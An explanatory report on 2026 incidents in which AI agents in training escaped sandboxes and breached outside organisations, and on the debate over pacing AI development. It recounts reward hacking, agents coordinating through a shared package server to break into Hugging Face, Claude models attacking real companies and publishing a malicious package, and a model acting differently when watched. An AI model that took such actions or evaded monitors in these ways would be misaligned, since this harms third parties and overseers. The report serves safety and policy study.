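# Can frontier AI be developed at a safe pace while models keep finding flaws in their developers' own systems?

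## How models are trained and how they got out of their environments

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models that exist or are in training at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. In July 2026 both companies disclosed that models being tested had reached the open internet from environments meant to keep them off it, and had broken into the computers of organisations not involved in the tests. Frontier models are also getting better at finding flaws in software, and the barriers around them during training are also software. It is unclear whether development can continue safely under these conditions, and at what pace.

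### Training by trial and score

Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge but little skill at completing long tasks. Companies add that skill mainly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well.

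In a typical round of training with tools, the company gives the model a task, such as fixing a bug in a program so that it passes its tests. It also provides an environment, meaning the computers, files, tools and network connections that the model can use while it works. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident (August 2026) describes a separate container for each run, with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. The model works as an agent, meaning that it acts over many steps with tools. It runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, sometimes for days. Each attempt is called an episode. When an episode ends, a grader (usually another program) scores it, perhaps 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if they don't. In a common family of methods, the model makes many attempts at the same task, and the training program compares each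 score with the average. It then updates the model's internal numbers so that the steps in above-average attempts become more likely and the steps in the others less likely.

Training adjusts the model using only the score, so it reinforces whatever made the tests pass, whether the model fixed the bug or tampered with the tests. Researchers call such tampering reward hacking, and it is an old problem. In a recent case that OpenAI reported from its own training, an agent had to rebuild a software library that it could query but not see. It found a flaw in the set-up, got access to the original and copied it into its answer. The grader gave the answer a good score, and training reinforced what the agent had done.

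A company can repair such a task once it knows about it, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. The rest are hard to eliminate, partly because some tasks in a very large run are broken. A tool may be down or a file missing, and an unintended route may then be the only way to score. Companies also often want agents to find clever shortcuts, which makes it difficult to distinguish a good shortcut from cheating. OpenAI reviewed its models' written reasoning and found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the July incident. In one of those runs, the models also increasingly probed the surrounding infrastructure.

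A model still in training is less predictable than one on sale. It changes with every update, so last week's test results describe a slightly different model. Its developer may not have finished teaching it which systems to leave alone. It also tends to run with fewer protections, partly on purpose, because to measure the most a model can do in a hacking test, a company has to switch off the filters that would stop it from hacking. The protections seem to matter a good deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI retested its models on hacking tasks with the standing instructions and tooling of its coding product, Codex. Their tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its level in the barer research set-up. OpenAI designed that test itself and after the fact, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

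Experience with earlier models can also be misleading. OpenAI reports that those models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. A newer, more persistent model often kept trying, and sometimes tried to act outside the sandbox.

### The Hugging Face incident

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, many of them open to anyone. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a known vulnerability (a flaw that lets someone do what they should not be able to do) into an exploit (a working method of using the flaw). The two OpenAI models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public but ran here without its usual filters, and an internal research model of comparable scale. OpenAI had trained the internal model for persistence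 and for collaboration between agents, and did not intend to release it.

The agents' sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but they could connect to a package server inside OpenAI, from which agents could install software. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory, and many agents shared it. In practice, the containment, meaning all the technical barriers together, depended heavily on this one service.

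Trouble with the server had started two months earlier. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run whose task depended on files it could not access tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a file it needed, and other agents found such notes and began to answer them. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through the server, and an internal team saw some of this at about the time it happened. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

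Responders did not discover that agents had taken over the server until it broke down under the agents' traffic on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the flaw, reported it to JFrog and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. Later that week they got out through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same product. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the record as a series of signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

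A second account covers the days after 8 July. OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board on the package server and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

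The agents on the board soon divided up the work. One agent with a large budget of computing time handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. Some agents agreed to run experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but teach the others something. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the public internet, and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to release data they should have kept private. Within the day, the share of agents then active on the board who were taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. In all, about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to find clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

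According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, and they gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after getting into the first one. They took production credentials, rows from private datasets and four private code repositories. On the way they also used an account at another, unnamed service and a customer's sandbox at the cloud provider Modal, whose own platform stayed intact. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

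Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had informed law enforcement. It did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company's investigators pieced together about 17,600 logged events and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

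OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack while investigating a different break-in. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, where agents in further ExploitGym runs were extending their access. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack on its systems. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July, eight days after the Hugging Face attack had ended.

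The large numbers and the order of events in this account are probably sound, but individual anecdotes deserve less confidence. OpenAI is the only source for events up to 25 June and on 19 July, which fell outside the period that the METR and Redwood researchers examined. For the days between 26 June and the rebuilding of the server, the researchers saw only one transcript, from the agent believed to have been the first to gain administrator rights. For the attack itself, they had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning. Most of these have small gaps, and the researchers believe they capture a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board. But the researchers had only six days on the premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running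 GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They say they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

### Anthropic's open routes

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. The six runs belonged to three separate incidents, the earliest in April. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and published its findings on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

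The tests in these cases were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside partner, Irregular, supplied the environments. Claude's instructions described everything as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, so getting out did not require an unknown flaw.

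The three models behaved differently when they reached real systems. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in every run that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. It had first reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials Claude then used to gain further access. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the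 newest model was the one that stopped, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic classes these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models, and contrasts them with OpenAI's case, where models exploited a novel flaw to escape. Anthropic has an interest in drawing that contrast, but the distinction is real and affects the remedy. Testing the connections before the exercise would have shown that the machines were online, and Anthropic lists that check, along with live monitoring of the logs, among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. No such check would have found the flaw in OpenAI's package server, because nobody knew about it, including the manufacturer. A company can guard against ordinary mistakes by taking more care, but to guard against undiscovered flaws it needs either further barriers that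 hold when one fails or a model that doesn't look for such flaws.

OpenAI's case also involved ordinary mistakes. Many agents shared one credential to the package server. Staff let a suspicious run continue in June. On 19 July, agents used an operating system flaw that was already public, along with keys that the earlier attack had left in a readable place. The undiscovered flaw let the agents out, but routine care could have prevented a fair part of what happened before and after.

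### Expected escapes and a safe pace

How often should a developer expect a model to get out? Let N be the number of episodes it runs per day, a the share of episodes in which the model tries to leave its permitted scope, and s the share of those tries that succeed. Then:

expected escapes per day = N × a × s

As an illustration, suppose a company runs 1,000,000 episodes a day, the model tries to get out in 0.1% of them (a), and 0.1% of those attempts succeed (s). That makes 1,000 attempts a day, and the company should expect one escape a day, even though the model stays within bounds in 99.9% of episodes and the sandbox stops 99.9% of attempts. To reduce this to one escape a year at the same volume, the company would have to cut a × s by a factor of 365, by lowering either rate or both.

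Few real values are available. Anthropic's review found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, which puts the product at roughly one in 23,500, about forty times the one in a million used in the illustration. But those runs were hacking tests with the route open, and the rate should be much lower in ordinary training. For OpenAI's July tests, if "tens of thousands" of agents means 20,000 to 100,000, the 1,200 on the message board put *a* at 1% to 6% for that one kind of trespass. These were also hacking tests, and many of the tasks had no legitimate solution.

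The formula gives an average, which can hide clusters of escapes. If every episode were independent, the company in the illustration would see at least one escape on about 63% of days. But in July the episodes were not independent. One agent found a way through and posted it, which sharply raised s for every agent that read the post. At one escape a day, 700 escapes would take nearly two years, but OpenAI had that many in a few days. A developer can therefore go months without an escape and still have a high average risk, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

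Different kinds of safety work lower the two rates. OpenAI names three safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the August 2026 post that announced a two-week pause in some of its RL training. Alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, lowers a by making unauthorised actions less likely. Security measures lower s by limiting what a model can reach. Monitoring, the automated and human checking of what models do, also lowers s when it stops an attempt in time, and can still limit the damage when it comes late. OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, though it made that judgement already knowing how the attack unfolded.

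Growing capability tends to increase the number of escapes. A model that is better at finding flaws raises s against the same sandbox, a more persistent one may raise a, and larger training runs raise N. A safe pace is one at which capabilities grow no faster than developers can reduce a and s. If the next generation gets through the same barriers twice as often and the company runs twice as many episodes, a has to fall to a quarter of its old value to keep the number of escapes the same. Keeping that number the same isn't enough if it was too high to begin with, or if a more capable model does more harm each time it escapes.

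## The main positions on whether a safe pace is possible

People were arguing about whether to slow AI down before the break-ins of 2026. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected that the letter missed most of the technical detail and didn't explain where developers ought to pause. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, were so great that society neither could nor should give it up forever. But in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), the company also suggested an agreed yearly limit on how fast frontier capabilities grow.

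The July incidents made the dispute more concrete. A safe pace requires developers to reduce how often models try to escape, and how often they succeed, as fast as the models improve. People disagree about whether such a pace exists, how slow it would be and who would have to keep to it. They take four broad positions, though some people don't fit neatly into one. Altman, for instance, has endorsed slower progress, while his company makes the most detailed case that defences can keep up.

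### Engineering can keep up

OpenAI bases its case on the expectation, stated in August 2026, that models will "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models. Its reasoning is roughly that a human security team improves slowly and eventually falls behind the models it has to contain, which improve every few months, while a team of models improves whenever the models do. On this view, the skill that lets an agent find a hole in its sandbox also lets another agent, working for the developer, find it first.

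The developer has other advantages over an agent trying to escape. It can search for flaws before training starts, use far more computing power on the search, and shut down the run. A more capable model raises s, the share of escape attempts that succeed, when it attacks and lowers it when it defends. OpenAI is betting that more capable models will help defence at least as much as attack.

In the autumn, OpenAI used its own models to look for flaws in its systems. It had already cut its frontier models off from the live internet during training and given them an "offline world" of saved web pages to browse instead. On 20 September a model got out of that world through a configuration error, and OpenAI stopped frontier training until 1 October. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces the company's account of what it did during the pause. OpenAI had teams of agents,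 running on its best hacking models, attack its research environments to find weaknesses first, a practice called red-teaming. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors, but they did find previously unknown flaws, including ways out of the virtual machines that are supposed to separate a model's work from the computer underneath. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the company's tools built around these models "have secured us far beyond what we could have unassisted".

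After July, OpenAI also reduced the number of services through which a model might reach the internet, keeping some for purposes such as logging and authentication. The red-teaming agents found flaws in almost all the remaining services that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then installed software patches, tightened its network limits and told the vendors. This is good evidence that models can find flaws people have missed. But the agents found these flaws after OpenAI had already spent two months hardening its systems, and nobody can tell from the number found how many are left.

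OpenAI doesn't expect to find every flaw. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers of protection, so that if one fails, another should prevent or limit the harm. The company concedes that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on alignment once employees and customers start using the model. A model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

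OpenAI also prepares a safety case before certain RL runs that it expects to raise capabilities significantly. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. That evidence now includes red-teaming with large amounts of computing power.

The clearest improvement OpenAI can point to is in monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. The September escape was a fairer test because it was not staged. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI has also built a central control that can stop further output from models in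 research workloads within 35 seconds of a command.

Outside reviewers have also found weaknesses in the monitoring. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research discovered several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

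Monitors now read the reasoning that models write out while they work. Brockman said this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, OpenAI also accepts that future models may discover weaknesses nobody knows about today, and that it can't yet isolate its systems completely because some monitoring and testing need outside connections.

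The optimistic case therefore needs four things to be true:

1. Models working for the defence find flaws at least as fast as models trying to get out, and developers repair them in time.
2. An agent that gets past one barrier usually meets another that the same flaw does not defeat.
3. Monitors can still make sense of what models are doing as the models become more capable.
4. A developer stops when its evidence of safety falls short, even if its competitors carry on.

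OpenAI writes that its new requirements slow the release of models. In a post quoted in Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*, Altman wrote, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'". He expects safeguards to cost a good deal and thinks they are worth it. On 30 November he and Brockman went further and proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. In OpenAI's account of its own training, though, delay comes mostly from meeting a safety standard, which would allow fast progress if its models could do the security work quickly enough.

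### Capabilities have to grow more slowly

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also believes that careful engineering can make AI safe, but he doubts that it can do so at the present speed. In September 2026 he called for pacing, which means slowing, but not stopping, the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why he came to support pacing.

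One is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. He calls this recursive self-improvement. In its full form, AI systems would build more capable successors without human involvement. He says the industry is only at the beginning of that process, but that if left unchecked, it could progress faster than people can understand and control the results.

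His other reason is the Hugging Face attack. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same disregard for its instructions could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't see the attack as one company's failure, since Anthropic and others have had similar, less severe incidents. He argues that every frontier company should behave as if the attack had happened to it.

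The two reasons support each other. A repair that takes six months is quick enough if next year's models resemble this year's, but too late if a harmless swarm could become ruinous in that time. But Amodei reports the figure of 6 to 12 months as a worry, and the case for urgency depends a good deal on it. Someone who expected the same danger in five years could accept the rest of his argument and still see less need to slow down now.

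Slowing down is also only useful if developers can do something with the extra time. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because developers would have had nothing useful to do with it. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do cheat, deceive and hack, so researchers can study these behaviours directly. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the uses he has in mind for the time: running operations better, aligning models with human values, testing them for longer, and advancing interpretability,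 the study of what happens inside a model.

The comparison with bacteria raises a difficulty for Amodei's own plan. If the models of 2023 were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the models of 2026, the same may be true of today's models and the future ones that worry him most. His plan depends on what researchers learn from the present generation carrying over to its dangerous successors. That is plausible for reward hacking, which has persisted across generations, but less clear for behaviours that may appear only when a model is much more capable than its overseers.

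Amodei's plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. These are outside reviewers who work inside the company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

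In a second essay in November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains why he would go no further than slowing down. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and gives three grounds:

- Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.
- AI will bring great benefits, above all in medicine and science.
- It is possible to build AI safely, and if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, it would stop.

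Amodei argues that the chance of disaster from AI development depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. In his view, good choices can make the risks very small, though never zero.

Anthropic therefore tries to stay at the frontier and behave responsibly there, which it hopes will pull competitors towards the same practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". For example, he says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies become more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for a company that is ahead, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. By the time of the second essay, Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least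 six weeks, and he was asking for legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Employees across the industry had made a related but more modest request in July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter signed by more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier. It argues that society may need the option of buying time, because the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier, and every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

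Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment.

Signing the letter doesn't necessarily mean supporting a slowdown now. The letter calls for a working way to slow development but leaves open when to use it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers the industry in his newsletter, thinks this was deliberate. In his view, separating the preparation from the decision to slow down let people sign even if they doubted that the time had come or held quite different views of the risk (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

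Comments from several signatories, quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, support his view. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

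The case for pacing borrows much of the case for engineering and adds premises of its own:

1. At the present rate, capabilities grow faster than developers can make them safe.
2. Developers can turn extra time into safety, because what they learn from current models carries over to stronger ones.
3. Some achievable pace is slow enough to be safe.
4. Enough competitors slow down as well, or the lead over those who don't is large enough to spend.

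Some of Amodei's critics say no one has shown the third of these claims, while those on the other side deny the first and fourth.

### Careful operation is not enough

Mowshowitz replied to the second essay in December 2026, labeling Amodei's view the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", the idea that a company can reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level by running its operations very well and being moderately cautious. Mowshowitz grants that this is partly true, because careless developers can make the risks much worse and safeguards do in practice solve most of the problems with today's systems, leaving aside economic and social effects.

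Amodei asserts that AI can be safe if everyone does their job, but Mowshowitz finds no argument for this in the essay. He sees no explanation of why Anthropic should be able to build more powerful systems safely, or of why Amodei expects to notice and stop if it cannot. He asks for "a much better safety case".

The second complaint may be the more damaging. A promise to stop is useful only if the company would recognise when to stop. The person deciding would be running a company with a great deal to lose, and would be relying on tests that the models may be able to recognise as tests.

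*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes the testing of OpenAI's model Astra. Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, so good behaviour in a test was weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. When the testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, that reasoning became much shorter. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. This suggests that a developer may have to decide on a release without knowing whether the model is safe, and that commercial pressure then favours going ahead, though it doesn't show that Astra is dangerous.

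OpenAI's safety cases only partly answer Mowshowitz, because they address whether a given training run can proceed securely with the barriers now in place. He wants an argument that good engineering can manage the whole course of development, up to systems far more capable than people. A company could write a sound safety case for each of its next five runs and still have no such argument. But the lack of a published argument doesn't show that the project is impossible, and Amodei could reasonably reply that nobody can write a detailed safety case for a system that doesn't exist. The disagreement is then about who carries the burden of proof. Someone who thinks the worst outcome is an expensive botnet will let developers continue until evidence of danger appears, while someone who thinks it is the permanent loss of human control will want evidence of safety first.

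Mowshowitz disputes Amodei's other grounds for rejecting a pause. He thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, and that there would be ways to manage China if it were the only worry. He wants Amodei to answer a question from the writer Scott Alexander about whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. If Amodei would still say no, his objection to pausing doesn't depend on China.

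Mowshowitz is also sceptical about the race to the top, because it draws other companies into racing on capabilities as well as safety, and because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He supports independent audits and embedded evaluators, but expects that a company that wants to meet such requirements only on paper will be able to. In an earlier post, he wrote that Anthropic's approach looks good to someone who thinks the problems are hard but solvable with that approach, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that.

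He does not demand an immediate halt in his reply, and he endorsed the employees' letter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do demand one, for reasons they set out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which appeared before the break-ins. They argue that developers neither choose nor fully understand the goals that come out of training. In their view, a system far more intelligent than people, with goals that differ from theirs, would take what it needed and leave humanity without the means to survive.

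Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers could not learn from the decisive failure, as engineers normally learn from failures, because it would come only once the system was too powerful to correct. They want an international agreement that stops everyone from building superintelligence, because a careful developer's restraint achieves little if another developer keeps building it.

What happened in 2026 fits part of this argument. Training produced agents that pursued a score in ways nobody had intended, and OpenAI's internal research model led an attack that OpenAI had not foreseen. But the same models almost entirely stopped attacking out-of-scope systems when OpenAI retested them in the set-up of an ordinary product, so their behaviour was far from fixed. The argument for a halt depends on extrapolating from such models to a system that nobody could correct. It assumes that methods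 which work on today's models will fail on much stronger ones, that developers won't see the failure coming in time, and that a halt could cover everyone.

Rodriguez doesn't call for a halt in her discussion of the options, but she points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do now. She thinks today's models alone could still transform science, medicine and the economy. If she is right, a halt would give up whatever only stronger models could achieve, but not all the benefits of AI.

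### No general slowdown is needed

Opponents of a slowdown have several independent arguments. One is national competition, which President Donald Trump has argued most bluntly. In September he rejected the calls to slow down, saying the US must keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins". If the first country to build very powerful AI gains a lasting advantage, a delay that lets a rival get there first could do more harm than the accidents it prevents.

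China's response gave this argument some support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but this falls well short of an agreement to slow down.

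Amodei shares the concern about China. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from Chinese companies so that the US can take more time, and he estimates that the American lead is usually 6 to 12 months at most. His disagreement with Trump is therefore partly about how long a delay the lead allows. A lead of that size allows a delay of weeks or a few months, but not the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, unless the restrictions widen it or China slows down too.

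Another argument is that the incidents were ordinary security failures that engineers already know how to fix. Both companies' summer incidents resulted from ordinary mistakes, and the September escape used a configuration error, which supports this view. Alberto mentions "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence" as one possible explanation for the year's hacks but does not commit to it.

Anthropic at one point leaned the same way. According to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, the company wrote in a letter to Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". On this view, developers should check connections, limit access, install patches promptly and watch the logs, as any bank does, and halting research over a badly configured network would be disproportionate.

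Anthropic later walked that letter back, and the argument is incomplete. A misconfiguration explains how Claude was able to reach real companies, but not why Claude Opus 4.7 carried on once it knew its target was real. Routine care also couldn't have fixed the flaw in OpenAI's package server, because no one had discovered it yet. Anyone who rejects a slowdown altogether must also believe that the problems left after ordinary repairs are tolerable and will stay so as models improve.

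Others object that frontier companies would benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, called Amodei's second essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that frontier companies can afford many lawyers, so they would write the rules and shut out later entrants. He also criticizes Amodei for writing pages on how to align AI and nothing on how to align the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. As a founder of a smaller AI company, Le Pogam has an interest in the matter.

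But Altman, who leads an incumbent, has made a similar point. In July he said the main difficulty was finding a way to slow down that wouldn't let the largest developers use regulation to close the market and wouldn't look like collusion between them. He added that some people, knowingly or not, may have used real risks to argue for concentrating control of the technology in a few hands. TechCrunch's coverage of OpenAI raised a related problem of trust, since large developers may profit from making their systems sound more dangerous than they are.

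The charge deserves weight in the design of any rules, but it has little bearing on whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a warning that is also true. The companies' conduct gives mixed evidence about their motives. Amodei lists choices that cost Anthropic business, such as keeping its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June while a limited set of partners used them to strengthen their defences. But ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic continued to release advanced models after calling for slower progress. The companies' leaders would have had little reason to delay their own products if they wanted only to hold back competitors. The continued releases may suggest that they are less frightened than they sound, although competitive pressure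 could also explain those releases.

Amodei's hopes for AI are also an argument for speed. He believes that it could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, each year of delay means deaths that could have been prevented, and these should be weighed against the deaths an accident might cause. The number depends on how much a slower pace would delay cures, since laboratories could still use the current frontier model during a pause in training the next one.

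Either of two claims would be enough to justify opposing any general slowdown. The first is that ordinary security work can keep the remaining risk low. The second is that a slowdown would do more harm than that risk, whether by handing the lead to a rival, entrenching the largest companies or delaying cures.

### Where the positions divide

Evidence from 2026 bears on most of these premises, and the disagreement turns on five questions:

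1. Can developers repair flaws as fast as their models find them?
2. Can containment hold against flaws that nobody has found yet?
3. Can training produce capable models that don't look for ways out?
4. How much useful work do developers lose by keeping their models contained?
5. What does a pause achieve, and can one company slow down if the others don't?

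## Whether flaws can be fixed as fast as models find them

Models now find flaws very quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents found 2,308 possible flaws in the Linux kernel in 12 hours. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs Android phones, supercomputers and cloud services, and people have been checking its code for decades. But attackers can use a flaw until the affected machines are running a fix, so whether developers can keep up depends on every step between finding a flaw and installing its fix.

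### From discovery to installation

Repair usually takes seven steps:

1. Find a suspected flaw by reading or testing the code.
2. Reproduce it by triggering it on a test machine, which shows that it is real.
3. Rank it by the harm it could do, to decide what to fix first.
4. Write a patch.
5. Review the patch, to make sure that it closes the flaw without breaking anything else.
6. Release a new version of the software with the patch in it.
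7. Install that version on every machine that runs the software.

AI has mostly sped up the first four. Google's threat intelligence group counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to The Indian Express (2026). Models also help sort what they find. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme for securing open-source software in which an automated system removes duplicates and likely false alarms, and security engineers confirm the strongest findings by hand.

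Review is slower because somebody has to take responsibility for the code. Kundu's *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports* describes the strain on Linux earlier in the year. Torvalds, who created Linux and still oversees its kernel, complained that people using the same AI tools kept reporting the same bugs, which made unnecessary work for the few developers trying to fix them. He also pointed out that even a trivial fix can cause a new problem.

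People have also managed to fix flaws faster. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026) describes an August test version of the kernel with more than 400 fixes from over 230 contributors, at a stage when the number of changes normally shrinks. AI tools found many of the bugs, but people wrote and submitted the fixes.

Installing a fix may be the hardest step to automate, because the fix can break something else a business depends on. Goldman (2026) describes security teams filing tickets, patching systems one by one and tracking how everything is connected so that they don't disrupt the company.

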